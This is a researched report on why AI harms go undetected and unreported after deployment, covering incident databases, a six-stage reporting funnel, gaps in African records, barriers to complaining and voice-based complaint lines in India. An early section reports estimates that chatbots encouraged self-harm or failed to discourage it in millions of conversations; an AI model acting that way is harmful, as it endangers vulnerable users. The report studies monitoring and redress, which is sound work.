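# Detecting AI harms where few people file complaints

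## How AI harms are found after release, and where reports get lost

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how an AI system behaves, and how it affects people, after an organisation has put it into use. Developers now commonly test their systems before release, but they do so in controlled settings, and a model can give different answers to the same question. Some failures appear only once the system is working with real users, files and institutions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts any type of measurement as monitoring, continuous or not, once a system is at least partly in working operation. It covers only the system and the components it interacts with, but harm often occurs beyond them. An affected person, meaning anyone the system's output has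 an effect on, may never have used the system or heard of it.

AI harms are usually recorded as incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe the two best-known public collections in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Contributors and editors compile the AI Incident Database (AIID), mostly from news articles, and accept alleged harms and near harms that involve an AI system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the other, an automated monitor that sorts news stories with language models. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses "incident" only for actual harm, including violations of rights, and "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

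A count of incidents means little without a measure of exposure, which is the number of people, conversations or cases that came into contact with an AI system or its decisions. That number is the denominator of a harm rate. Mengesha and colleagues estimated it for US conversations in which a person turns to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, at about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations therefore rose, while the harm rate fell from roughly 60% to a third. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to every competing product. The AIID held only two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, some of them safety tests or general warnings, so someone who read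 only those entries would have seen a small problem growing sixfold.

There are two broad ways to find harms. Passive reporting relies on affected people, staff or journalists to come forward. In active follow-up, an investigator starts with a known group of exposed people and asks each of them what happened. Active follow-up costs more, but it shows who has not answered, whereas passive reporting cannot distinguish those people from people who came to no harm.

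### Three ways of meeting an AI system

How much an affected person can notice depends on how the system reaches them. A scoring system that an agency or lender runs on files it already holds can be hidden from the people it scores. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a national child-welfare model in an unnamed Latin American country. The model scores 3.9 million children on 280 variables from seven administrative sources. A family with a high score sees no screen or product name, and may notice only a visit from a social worker. Eticas, Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, audited the model and delivered its findings in March 2020. It found that in practice the model detected poverty, and that it often scored children who had not been in its training data. The full audit has never been published.

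Other systems reach people through a health or farm worker. Robot Laura, which predicts when hospital patients in Brazil are about to deteriorate, had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 centres by 2021, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. The nurse who sees an alert may never learn how the patient fared after discharge, and the patient, who knows the outcome, doesn't know about the alert. A farmer is in much the same position when a crop fails after an extension worker passes on advice from a chatbot.

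People who use an app or platform directly at least know its name and can take a screenshot. But apps also affect people who have never used them, such as the girls in Almendralejo, Spain, whose classmates used an app in 2023 to make fake nude images from their photographs. The girls could still find out because the images circulated among people they knew.

### Six filters between a harm and a public record

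Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that a harm must pass through to enter an incident database. Someone must be able to notice the harm (detection) and recognise that an AI system contributed to it (attribution). A record must be made and kept (recording), then reach a person who reports it (disclosure). The database must pick up that report (capture), and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

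Slow harms tend to go undetected. When a score slightly reduces many families' benefits, there is no visible event to notice. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and found 316 cases of sexualisation and 79 of addiction or compulsive use. They warn against treating these counts as a ranking of how common each harm is among children. Dependency develops in private and rarely produces an event that anyone could report.

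Harm is hardest to attribute to an AI system when the system is hidden from the public. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite an inventory of 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America, for which there is little or no public information on whether an algorithm is in use or which institution runs it. A journalist could cover families who lost a benefit and never learn that software was involved. That story would not reach the OECD monitor, because the monitor receives only news events that a commercial news service has tagged with an AI-related concept such as machine learning or facial recognition.

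Records of AI harms can disappear or be kept from the public. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a case at a New Jersey high school where AI-generated nude images of students circulated in private group chats. The police recovered no images, which hampered their investigation, but the case still entered the AIID because parents organised and the press covered it. The child-welfare audit produced a detailed record that the public has never seen. Amnesty International was denied access to Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that matches residents' records across databases, so it published its methodology and human rights findings instead of a completed audit. Affected people also have reasons for not reporting harm, and outside a few jurisdictions no AI-specific law requires operators to disclose it.

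Whether the AI Incident Database (AIID) records a harm depends on a small number of people and on the language they read. At the time of Mengesha and colleagues' study, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors submit articles they come across, while some search actively and use machine translation. Richards and colleagues analysed 962 AIID incidents and found that the underlying reports are almost exclusively in English. News coverage of AI is itself geographically uneven. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) drew on 42,853 news articles about AI, of which 42.9% came from the United States and about 4% from Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Uganda combined.

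The scope of incident databases excludes some real harms and includes events that have harmed nobody. AIID editors look for discrete incidents, so a lending model that marks down applicants from certain postcodes for years does not easily meet their criteria. The OECD's hazard category is broad. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,533 entries in early December 2026, and among the newest were a rating agency's stress test of how AI might affect company credit and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit.

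The losses multiply from one filter to the next. Suppose two places, A and B, have 1,000 harms each. The pass rates below are invented, and each applies only to the harms that got through the previous filter. B's rates are half of A's except at the scope filter, where they are equal.

| Filter | Pass rate in A (invented) | Harms left in A | Pass rate in B (invented) | Harms left in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
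| Start | – | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |
| Detection | 80% | 800 | 40% | 400 |
| Attribution | 70% | 560 | 35% | 140 |
| Recording | 80% | 448 | 40% | 56 |
| Disclosure | 50% | 224 | 25% | 14 |
| Capture | 50% | 112 | 25% | 3.5 |
| Scope | 90% | 101 | 90% | 3 |

A ends up with about 101 records and B with about 3. No single filter differs by more than a factor of two, but five such differences multiply to a factor of 32, and a reader of the database would think A was the more dangerous place. The table can also help decide where to spend money. If the database hired translators and captured every report that B produced, B's total would rise to about 13, because only 14 harms are left by that stage. Raising detection and attribution in B to A's level would have the same effect without changing the database.

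In practice, the filters are not independent. A person with good English, a lawyer and a journalist friend passes several at once, so B's three records probably describe B's best-connected victims. Nobody can work back from 3 records to 1,000 harms without knowing the pass rates, so estimating how many harms are missing requires other data as well as the count.

### Why few African records do not mean few African harms

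Between February 2020 and July 2026, African countries accounted on average for about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD monitor and about 4.2% of those in the AIID (Iradukunda, 2026, *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*). Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population. The AIID had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues counted them, so 4.2% is about sixty incidents. Most of the African incidents in the two databases involve deepfakes, scams and fraud, which Iradukunda calls information-related harms.

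Some of the gap may be real, since Africans may encounter fewer AI systems than Americans do and so suffer fewer AI harms. Without figures on exposure, nobody can say how much of the gap this explains. But the two databases' counts for Africa over the same months differ threefold, which suggests that the method of collection matters a good deal. Iradukunda notes that the AIID scans African news outlets and fact-checking services, and attributes the remaining shortfall to both databases' reliance on harms that become public.

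Iradukunda suggests that ease of discovery plausibly also explains why information harms dominate the known cases. A deepfake is public, so a fact-checker can identify it from a desk, whereas the evidence of a wrongful refusal of benefits is in an office file. The idea is hard to test because so few people have looked for other kinds of harm. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia. They found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa. Galdon Clavell's organisation, Eticas, is paid to carry out audits and wants funders to require them, so it has an interest in the conclusion, though anyone who knows of a missing audit can correct the count.

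AI incident collections under-represent other places too, though Africa is an extreme case. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined a third collection, AIAAIC, in May 2024. Of its 905 incidents, 46.9% concerned the United States and 2.3% India, the most populous country in the world. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, lists among its limitations that databases built on media coverage also over-represent large, English-speaking AI actors. Harms from a small local vendor's credit model are therefore less likely to be recorded, both because few reporters cover AI where the model is used and because the vendor's name doesn't attract their attention.

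OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. A falling share can mean that a harm has become rarer, or only that editors are choosing to cover other topics.

### What operators monitor

The organisations that run AI systems hold data that no newspaper has, so one might hope that they see what the databases miss. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked practitioners about this in three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants from companies, universities, civil society and US federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers alongside. Rao and colleagues sorted the results into six kinds of monitoring:

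- functionality: whether the system still works as intended, or its performance has drifted;
- operations: whether the service runs consistently across its infrastructure;
- human factors: how people and the system interact, and whether its outputs are clear and of good quality;
- security: where the system is open to attack and misuse;
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and policies;
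- large-scale impacts: its wide downstream effects, including whether it helps people to flourish.

An operator can do much of this from system logs, without speaking to anyone outside the organization. But a benefits score could run without interruption, predict its target accurately and resist every attack, and still cut off families who qualify if the target was a poor measure of need. Monitoring human factors and large-scale impacts comes closest to catching this kind of failure. Rao and colleagues found more gaps and barriers in human factors than in any other category, and human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. They suggest the area may be underexplored.

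The practitioners complained that they have no trusted guidelines for monitoring, and one participant found it "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The correct answers needed to check a live system arrive late, are expensive or do not exist. A model's developer does not know how customers use it unless the companies that deploy it monitor its use and share what they learn, and participants saw little incentive for anyone to report incidents. One participant said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so it is subject to the same funnel. Individual incident reports also work poorly for a harm spread over thousands of people when none of them can see it in their own case.

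These are the views of people who chose to attend American workshops, and Rao and colleagues were mainly thinking of generative AI. The views give a fair picture of what worries practitioners, but they don't show how often monitoring fails. A ministry that runs a scoring formula on its own servers may do less monitoring than any firm represented at the workshops.

Operators also know little about who their users are. Participants wanted to learn, without collecting identifying details, whether users were children, doctors or people in elder care, since that affects what harm an error can do. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Citing earlier research, Rao and colleagues add that people may not report a problem if reporting is a burden or if they don't know they can. Pop-ups also appear only to users, so the nurse may see one, but the patient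 and the family with the high score will not.

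## Why people who are harmed do not complain

A harm usually reaches a database only after the person who suffered it has taken several steps. In an invented example, Akinyi sells vegetables in a market town in western Kenya and has borrowed small sums from a phone-based lender for two years, using her husband's phone. One week she asks for 5,000 shillings to buy stock. The lender's new scoring model gives low scores to people who share a phone, so the lender turns her down in a one-line text message. Nobody outside the company will hear of this unless Akinyi notices that something is wrong, thinks somebody is at fault, suspects that software was involved and finds an office that handles such problems. She must also decide that a complaint is worth losing a morning's trade, and feel safe making one.

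Few researchers have followed people harmed by AI through these decisions. Researchers know far more about violence against women, because they have long asked women in surveys what happened to them and whom they told. The comparison is useful, even though violence is a very different harm from a refused loan, because a woman whose husband hits her already knows that she has been harmed and by whom. If she stays silent, the reason must lie in the later decisions.

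### Noticing a harm and blaming someone for it

Akinyi notices the refusal because she needed the money, but she has much less reason to think that anyone wronged her, since lenders turn people down every day. *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (Rana, 2026) describes the same difficulty in an American hiring case. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that iTutorGroup's hiring program screened out every woman over 54 and every man over 59. Over 200 people with the right qualifications were part of the case, which the company settled in 2023 for $365,000. A rejected applicant often cannot tell whether anyone read the application, let alone which rule it failed. Someone comparing all 200 applications could have spotted the age limits, but each applicant could see only their own.

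Similarly, a gig worker may get fewer jobs from a platform without knowing what score the platform assigned, or whether turning down a job last week lowered it. Rana used court decisions, settlements and published reports and interviewed nobody, so the paper explains what affected people cannot see, but not how they understand their situation.

People may also see clearly what happened to them but not think of it as a wrong. WHO's *New brief highlights gaps and recommendations for improving violence data on women* (2026) advises survey teams to ask women about specific acts instead of asking whether they have experienced sexual violence. Social norms make some of these acts seem normal, so women leave them out when they answer the general question. A form that asks "Has an AI system harmed you?" has the same weakness, and it is probably worse. Akinyi would answer no to that question, but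 she might well answer yes if asked whether a lender had turned her down after she had repaid every earlier loan.

At this stage, a radio programme could help by describing the refusals other borrowers have had, and listeners might recognise their own cases. But the broadcaster would first need to know about the pattern, and the lender holds the records that would reveal it.

### Suspecting a machine

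If Akinyi does blame the lender, she will probably think a clerk was responsible rather than an AI. Pew Research Center's *AI awareness around the world* (2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing at all. India and Kenya were the only countries where fewer than half had heard even a little. According to BOOM's *India Ranks Lowest in Global Awareness of AI, Pew Survey Finds*, 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot, compared with about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. Men, young adults and people with more education were more likely to have heard a lot.

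In a survey of more than 3,000 South Africans, 37% had never heard of AI and another 36% had heard of it but knew very little about it (University of Cape Town, *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI*, 2025). Yet South African organisations already use AI behind the scenes in credit scoring and healthcare.

Other surveys seem to contradict these findings, largely because they reached different people. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global AI usage rankings* reports that 97.5% of Kenyan internet users had used an AI tool in the past month, the highest share among 54 countries. *AI use in SA surges across learning, work, life decisions* (Malinga, 2026) reports that 70% of South African adults in a survey for Google had used a chatbot. The Kenyan figure covers only internet users, and Google's survey ran online with 1,000 respondents. Pew Research Center interviewed people face to face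 in India, Kenya and South Africa in early 2025, so it could reach people who are never online. A company that surveys its customers through an app will miss those people, and may conclude that everyone knows about AI.

People who have heard of AI may still not realize when it is used to make decisions about them. Someone can use a chatbot every day and still assume that a clerk, rather than an AI system, refused their loan. People who don't complain do not necessarily trust AI, either. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) cites a 2021 poll by the Lloyd's Register Foundation in which distrust of AI was highest among people in lower-income countries. But people who distrust AI can object to its use on them only once they know about it.

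General lessons about AI would therefore help Akinyi less than one extra sentence in the text message to tell her that a computer program had scored her application, and only the lender can add that sentence.

### Finding somewhere to complain

Many complaint systems are designed for people who have their own phone or computer. Afrobarometer's *Digital divide in Africa closing but participation in digitalised economy still uneven* (2025), based on 53,444 interviews in 39 African countries, found that on average 47% of adults own a smartphone and 18% own a computer. ITWeb reports that 34% of women in Sub-Saharan Africa own a smartphone. *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026), from the mobile industry association GSMA, reports that 810 million women and 595 million men in low- and middle-income countries do not use mobile internet. Most of them know that it exists, and the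 barriers they name most often are the price of a handset, followed by literacy and digital skills.

Women who get online often use someone else's phone. In Pakistan, 28% of women who use mobile internet do not own an internet-enabled phone, compared with 4% of men, according to Profit's *Pakistan's mobile internet gender gap falls to 8%* (2026). Many of these women borrow a male relative's phone, according to Business Recorder, and TelecomLead's *GSMA Report* describes the same pattern in India and Ethiopia. Statistics on internet use count women who borrow phones as connected. They can send a complaint when the phone is free, but the reply will arrive on a device that their husband or brother reads.

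Recent figures for any one country can be hard to get. Research ICT Africa's *After Access surveys* (2026) are among the few nationally representative sources on phone ownership and digital skills in Africa. Before this year's surveys in Kenya and Rwanda, the organisation had last surveyed Kenya in 2022 and Rwanda in 2018.

Language requirements also exclude some people. In November 2026 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union body that monitors the continent's human rights charter, published a draft study of digital violence against women and invited comments. It accepted written submissions of up to five pages in English, French or Portuguese, according to AIthropology Lab's *The violence left out of the record* (2026). A woman who writes only Swahili, Amharic or Arabic could not respond without help, though the study covers countries where millions of people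 speak those languages. An organisation could write on her behalf, and the Commission may have had organisations in mind, but it would then receive her account second-hand.

People who get past these obstacles can still end up complaining to the wrong staff. Anthony and colleagues describe how multinational technology companies keep their policy and responsible-AI teams at headquarters, often in the United States, while regional offices handle sales and operations. People in poorer countries who seek redress tend to reach regional staff who, however well-meaning, are badly placed to help because their jobs have little to do with algorithmic harm.

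A leaflet with the right phone number would solve part of Akinyi's problem, and a recorded message in Dholuo would help if she reads little English. But she would still have no phone of her own, and the Nairobi office would still have no one who can change a score.

### Is it worth the trouble?

Suppose Akinyi knows where to go. Whether she goes depends on what she expects to get out of it. Put roughly, she will complain if

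p × R > c + q × L

where p is the chance that the complaint succeeds, R is what the remedy is worth to her, c is the cost of complaining, q is the chance that the lender punishes her for it and L is what the punishment would cost. Say the loan would have earned her 2,000 shillings, and one complaint in ten succeeds. She would need two trips to town at 300 shillings each in fares and lost sales, because the first office will be the wrong one. She also sees a 5% chance that the lender closes her account, which would cost her 4,000 shillings. The table shows how different changes would affect her choice.

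| Situation (all figures invented, in shillings) | Expected gain, p × R | Expected cost, c + q × L | Does she complain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 200 | 800 | No |
| A leaflet gives the right address and saves one trip | 200 | 500 | No |
| The lender cannot close her account | 200 | 600 | No |
| Half of all complaints succeed | 1,000 | 800 | Yes |
| Every complaint succeeds, but she lost only 200 shillings | 200 | 800 | No |

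The formula leaves out other reasons people complain, such as anger or wanting to spare their neighbours. It does imply that a harm that is small for each person will produce hardly any complaints, even where complaining works perfectly. Harm usually takes this form when a scoring formula is slightly wrong for a great many people. The formula also implies that accurate information can reduce complaints. If Akinyi believed that half of complaints succeed and then learned the true figure, she would stay at her stall rather than complain.

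Complaints are unlikely to succeed, partly because the other side holds the evidence. As Rana points out, an applicant who suspects discrimination has no record of which variables the system used or which version handled the application. Akinyi could tell an ombudsman that the refusal felt unfair, but she could not show that it had anything to do with her husband's phone.

The largest body of evidence on reporting and remedy concerns violence. allAfrica (2026) summarises a November 2026 brief by UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, with data from 54 countries. About 840 million women and girls have experienced physical or sexual violence. About 7% of women who experience it report it to the police, and 23% seek help from anyone, including family. Between 63% and 97% of reported cases end without a conviction. Nyaradzayi Gumbonzvanda, the agency's deputy executive director,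 said that justice systems "make silence the safest choice a woman can make." In most of the countries where UN Women has tracked help-seeking over time, fewer women seek help now than before.

These numbers fit the idea that people stay silent because complaints achieve nothing, but they don't prove it. A woman may stay silent out of shame, or because she wants the violence to stop but doesn't want her husband to go to prison. Either reason could keep her silent even if the courts convicted every offender.

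### When complaining is dangerous

Akinyi's risk is modest because she might only lose a lender. The family in the last section that gets a visit from a social worker because of a child-welfare score has much more at stake. The parents would have to complain to the agency that decides what happens to their child. A benefits claimant depends on the welfare office in the same way, and a driver depends on the platform that assigns rides. Telling these people about their rights doesn't make them less dependent. They would need somebody else to complain to, or somebody to complain on their behalf.

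In other cases the abuser is someone at home. In early November 2026 Kenya's statistics bureau presented a national health survey that included questions on violence against women through technology for the first time. According to AIthropology Lab, 26% of women aged 15 to 49 had experienced it at least once, and husbands and partners were among the most frequent perpetrators. So for some women, the phone they borrow belongs to the man they would be complaining about.

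Some victims risk prosecution if they complain. The African Commission's draft identifies five countries (the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania) where prosecutors can use provisions on morality or obscene publications against a woman whose intimate image somebody else shared without her consent, even if that person made the image with AI. A woman in Rwanda who takes a deepfake of herself to the police therefore gives them evidence they could use against her. In 2020, *Alternate Realities, Alternate Internets*, a Feminist Internet Research Network study of Ethiopia, Kenya, Uganda, Senegal and South Africa, had already described women who were punished under the law after others shared their information without consent.

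It is unclear how often prosecutors do this to women who complain, and a woman deciding whether to go to the police cannot find out. In these five countries, a woman who knows the law well has more reason to keep quiet than one who doesn't. Stigma adds to the risk of complaining. *Technology-facilitated gender-based violence in Africa*, the Association for Progressive Communications' account of a 2026 workshop, criticises legal systems for failing to give victims of online violence a way to report safely, without being judged against the idea of a "perfect" victim.

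### What the official records leave out

The Commission's draft is the first continent-wide study of digital violence against women, based on a sample of countries. The Commission asked for it in its 2024 *Resolution on the need to undertake a study on digital violence*. Sigi Waigumo Mwanzia, who founded the Digital Rights and Freedoms Regional Hub, compiled the draft from five regional reports on four countries each, covering 2019 to June 2026. The regional teams analysed laws and court rulings and interviewed officials, organisations and internet providers. Some also surveyed survivors.

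Official statistics on digital violence against women are scarce. According to AIthropology Lab, none of the four East African countries has a national database that records digital violence alongside other gender-based violence. Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania publish cybercrime statistics but do not separate women from men. Of the twenty countries, only Mauritius has a dedicated monitoring system. None of the twenty has a comprehensive law on digital violence against women or a dedicated legal response to violence through AI-generated content, so survivors rely on laws about cybercrime, defamation or public morality. If a police officer files a deepfake case as defamation, the statistics will probably not show that the victim was a woman or that AI was involved.

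Kenya now has a survey figure for how many women have experienced digital violence, but no official count of how many reported it, so it is impossible to calculate a reporting rate. Governments can then take a lack of recorded complaints as a sign that little is happening. According to the draft, underreporting widens the gap in the data, which makes the problem easier to set aside.

Surveys have filled some of the gap, but not reliably. Estimates for North Africa range from 11% to 89%, which Mwanzia and the regional teams attribute to incompatible methods. The draft also includes a figure of about one in three women across the studies, with no explanation of how studies with different samples and questions were combined. The Kenyan figure is better because it comes from a single national survey, but it covers every kind of digital violence and doesn't separate out cases involving AI.

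### Is low digital literacy the main cause?

Governments and companies often respond to underreporting with training and awareness campaigns, which is reasonable. Literacy and digital skills rank near the top of the barriers people report to the GSMA. UNICRI, the UN's institute for research on crime and justice, attributes the persistent underreporting of cybercrime to stigma and limited knowledge of rights. Using the internet often does not seem to be enough to teach people about digital safety. Afrobarometer's *Africans are increasingly online* (2026) found that 84% of internet users in seven countries went online at least a few times a week, but awareness of digital safety remained low. The telephone survey behind these findings took place in late 2024, according to TechAfrica News' *Afrobarometer Survey Highlights Digital Literacy and Cybersecurity Gaps Across Seven African Countries*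 (2026).

Low digital literacy does not seem to be the main cause, because people also rarely report harms that take no digital skill to recognise, such as being hit by a partner. Worldwide, 7% of women report violence to the police. The figure is 14% in the European Union, where nearly all adults can read and most are online, so something about richer countries does help, but it could as easily be better police as better-informed women. Regional rates of seeking any kind of help don't follow education. They are 16% in Asia, 31% in Africa and 40% in Latin America and the Caribbean, even though adult literacy is lower in Africa than in Asia.

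The comparison is limited because victims of violence already know things that Akinyi doesn't. Their silence can't show how many people drop out earlier because they never notice a harm or never suspect a machine. That number may be very large for hidden systems. The knowledge these people lack is mostly about their own case: that a program scored them, what data it used, and what the result was. A course in digital skills can't teach them this, and a lawyer with a laptop wouldn't know it either.

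Low digital literacy is probably not the main cause, though it makes complaint channels much harder to find and use. For visible harms such as deepfakes, fear and the lack of a remedy seem to matter more. For hidden harms, the first obstacle is that the operator does not disclose them. No one yet knows how much each cause contributes, because none of these surveys followed the same people from an AI harm to a complaint. A trial could measure this by telling one group of borrowers where to complain, giving another group a lender that must respond within a week, and counting the complaints from each.

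People who avoid the authorities may still tell someone else. In the European Union, 64% of women who experience violence confide in someone close to them, more than four times the share who go to the police. A quarter of Kenyan women told a survey interviewer about digital violence when asked.

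## Complaint channels for people who cannot use a form

Suppose Akinyi, the invented trader from the last section, tells her story in Dholuo to a paralegal, a community worker with basic legal training. She says the lender had always trusted her until it refused her a loan on Tuesday, and that it also refused her sister-in-law, who, like Akinyi, borrows her husband's phone. The shared phones are the best clue to what the scoring model is doing, though neither woman knows there is a scoring model. Whether anyone acts on the clue depends on how the paralegal and several strangers handle the story.

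### From a spoken account to a usable record

The paralegal first takes down the person's account. A conversation works better for this than a form with boxes for name, lender and amount, because with the form the phones will probably never come up. For *ICT-Enabled Grievance Redressal in Central India*, Marathe, O'Neill and colleagues (2016) listened to calls at the CM Helpline, the complaint line of the state government of Madhya Pradesh. One caller complained of having no water. After three rounds of questions, the operator learned that somebody's new balcony was blocking the road the water tankers used, and registered a complaint about illegal construction, a category the caller was unlikely to have chosen on a form.

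The complaint then loses detail in translation. The paralegal summarizes it in English for an office in Nairobi, and two refusals and two borrowed phones become "customer refused loan". Slang and allusion are especially hard to translate, and a threat translated word for word may not look like one. The Digital Rights Foundation, which runs a helpline in Pakistan for people who face abuse online, found that harassers there often use coded language and religious or political insinuation. According to Dawn, moderators and automated systems often misread this language.

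Somebody in Nairobi must then sort the complaints by type and urgency. The list of types matters. Of 17,490 CM Helpline complaints that Marathe and colleagues downloaded, 29.4% were in the category "other", which is probably where an AI harm would be filed. Urgency rules that suit other complaints can also be too slow for AI harms. The helpline's operators told people whose electricity had failed half an hour earlier to wait a day or two, which is sensible for a power cut but too long for a fake nude image that can spread through a school in an afternoon.

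Referral sends the complaint to someone who can act on it. One farmer told the helpline that he had received no compensation for a ruined soybean crop, that the village accountant would not give him the number of the damage survey, and that someone wanted a bribe. The operator recorded all of this. Two officials at different levels replied, in the same words, that he was ineligible because he had lost less than 25% of his crop. Neither mentioned the survey number or the bribe, and both repeated the assessment he wanted to check. People who question an AI score can easily be treated the same way and told that their score was too low.

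Replying to the complainant is also a chance to check whether the record is right. At the CM Helpline, an operator phones to ask whether the person is satisfied. If nobody answers after at least four attempts, the helpline closes the complaint and counts it as resolved. A woman who relies on a borrowed phone is more likely than most to miss those calls.

Before the record goes to researchers or an incident database, someone has to remove the details that could identify Akinyi while keeping enough for it to serve as evidence. If the lender has twelve customers in her village, the village and the exact day could identify her even without her name. The county and the month probably would not, and they would still let an analyst see that refusals rose after the lender changed its model.

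### The least a record must keep

An AI harm record can be short. It needs four facts:

- what happened, as close to the person's own words as possible, including who else it happened to;
- when it happened, and whether it is still going on;
- where, at least to the district;
- through which service: the app, office, phone number or health worker that delivered the decision or advice.

The record doesn't need to state that AI was involved, because an investigator can work that out later from the name of the service and the date. A case number lets staff add new information without asking the person to start again. This matters most to people who find it painful to describe what happened. UN News (2026) reports that police, lawyers and platform moderators repeatedly ask survivors of deepfake abuse to view and describe the material.

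Existing channels often ask for more than these four facts. The CM Helpline requires a name, a mobile number, a complete address and the responsible department. CGNet Swara, a voice service in the same part of India, expects callers to give the title and phone number of the official who should fix the problem. A caller can do this when a school's lunches are missing, but someone refused by a scoring model has no such official to name.

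### Voice lines on basic phones

CGNet Swara opened in 2010 to serve rural and mostly tribal communities in central India. A caller rings and hangs up, which costs nothing, and a computer rings back. The caller can record a message of up to three minutes or listen to other people's messages. Moderators check the facts with local contacts and publish the messages they approve on the phone line and on a website. Listeners can ring officials themselves. Five paid staff and a network of trained volunteers, called field champions, also press officials to act.

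*Revisiting CGNet Swara and its Impact in Rural India* (2015), an earlier study by the same researchers, counted 575,000 calls from 63,200 callers in the first five years. Most callers only listened, but at least 2,600 contributed the 6,900 published messages, some of which were songs and poems. The 2016 study compared the service with the much larger CM Helpline, where 300 operators answer calls.

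| | CGNet Swara | CM Helpline |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | An independent citizen-journalism group | The state government and a private call-centre firm |
| How people complain | They record a message | They talk to an operator |
| Languages callers can use | Any | Hindi |
| Volume up to March 2016 | 8,832 published reports since 2010 | 1,761,992 complaints since July 2014 |
| Outcome on record | 400 reports of a solved problem, about 5% | 62% closed with the complainant satisfied, 20% closed by senior officials without asking |

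CGNet Swara's 5% success rate and the government helpline's 62% are not directly comparable because the two services measure success differently. CGNet Swara counts a problem as solved only when somebody calls back to say so. Some contributors told the researchers that they had got what they wanted but never reported it, so 5% is too low. The helpline's 62% is too high. One man whose complaint the helpline had closed as "satisfied" said in an interview that nothing had changed. Officials at all four levels had given him the same answer, so he gave up and told the operator he was happy. In another case, officials gave the same response eleven times before the helpline closed the complaint because it could not reach the caller. The researchers observed only 44 complaints and interviewed eight complainants, too few to correct the 62% figure.

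Other Indian governments publish similar totals. According to Pratichi (2023), West Bengal's grievance cell handled more than a million complaints in just over two years and reported resolving 97% of them. Pal writes in *Beyond Digital-Box Ticking* that India's central system resolved 7,003,533 complaints between 2022 and 2024. Nobody can tell how many complainants would agree that their complaints were resolved unless someone calls a sample of them.

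The best example of CGNet Swara detecting a harm is a cholera outbreak. In July 2014 a bricklayer in the village of Gadhvayi recorded a message saying that three people had died in ten days. The village health worker had left, the medical officer did not respond, and no newspaper or television channel had covered the deaths. The moderators received the message at midnight and published it without their usual checks. Field champions phoned the district's chief medical officer, and a medical team arrived the next day and stayed for a week. The chief medical officer later confirmed that he had received the calls but did not connect them with CGNet Swara.

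Most cases move more slowly. Among solved problems whose dates the researchers could work out, the typical one had gone unfixed for a year before anyone posted it, and officials fixed it a median of eight days later. These figures exclude unsolved problems, and some of the researchers had helped create the service.

Neither design would suit Akinyi without changes. CGNet Swara turns away personal problems that don't apply widely, and her refused loan looks like one until somebody compares it with fifty others. The CM Helpline takes individual cases, but only about matters under the state government, and it keeps them private, so no outsider can notice that fifty people have the same problem. A voice line for AI harms would have to accept individual cases and let an independent group search them for repeats.

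The phone line would also need people who can help users in person, and a ministry that budgets only for the line should expect few calls. The India Forum (2021) describes how Mobile Vaani, a voice platform run by the Indian social enterprise Gram Vaani, uses volunteers to help villagers through welfare systems that have become more centralised and harder to navigate. Gram Vaani says it helped solve the problems of more than 800 people during the pandemic, including migrants trying to get home and families without food. GSMA's *Language and Digital Humanitarian Action* (2024) explains that the phone system relies on face-to-face support, partly because some users are not used to giving their views in public. CGNet Swara had trained more than 2,000 people in over 50 workshops by 2015.

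### Helplines as detection posts

An intermediary is a trusted person or body that reports for others. Health workers and paralegals can do this because people already talk to them about other problems, such as a sick child or a land dispute. Helplines depend on people calling, but their staff can ask every caller the same questions, so their records show patterns that can't be seen in scattered news stories.

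Meri Trustline, run by the Mumbai charity RATI Foundation, takes calls, WhatsApp messages and emails about online sexual abuse. Tattle's *Teaching an LLM to Read Platform Policies for Child Safety* (2026) describes what happens when someone shares a 14-year-old's intimate image. The child or a trusted adult contacts the helpline, which asks the platform to remove the image and gives the family a counsellor. About a tenth of the helpline's cases involve images manipulated with AI, according to StopVAW's *India* (2025).

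*Make it Real*, a report by RATI and the civic technology group Tattle, examined these cases. Women were the targets in 92% of the cases involving AI. Tattle says that in most cases of AI-made sexual content, the abuser had no earlier connection with the victim and used AI for lack of access to private photographs. Schools should therefore change their advice, because telling girls not to share intimate pictures won't protect them from an abuser who needs only an ordinary photograph. The press would have been unlikely to uncover this pattern, since victims rarely tell even close family.

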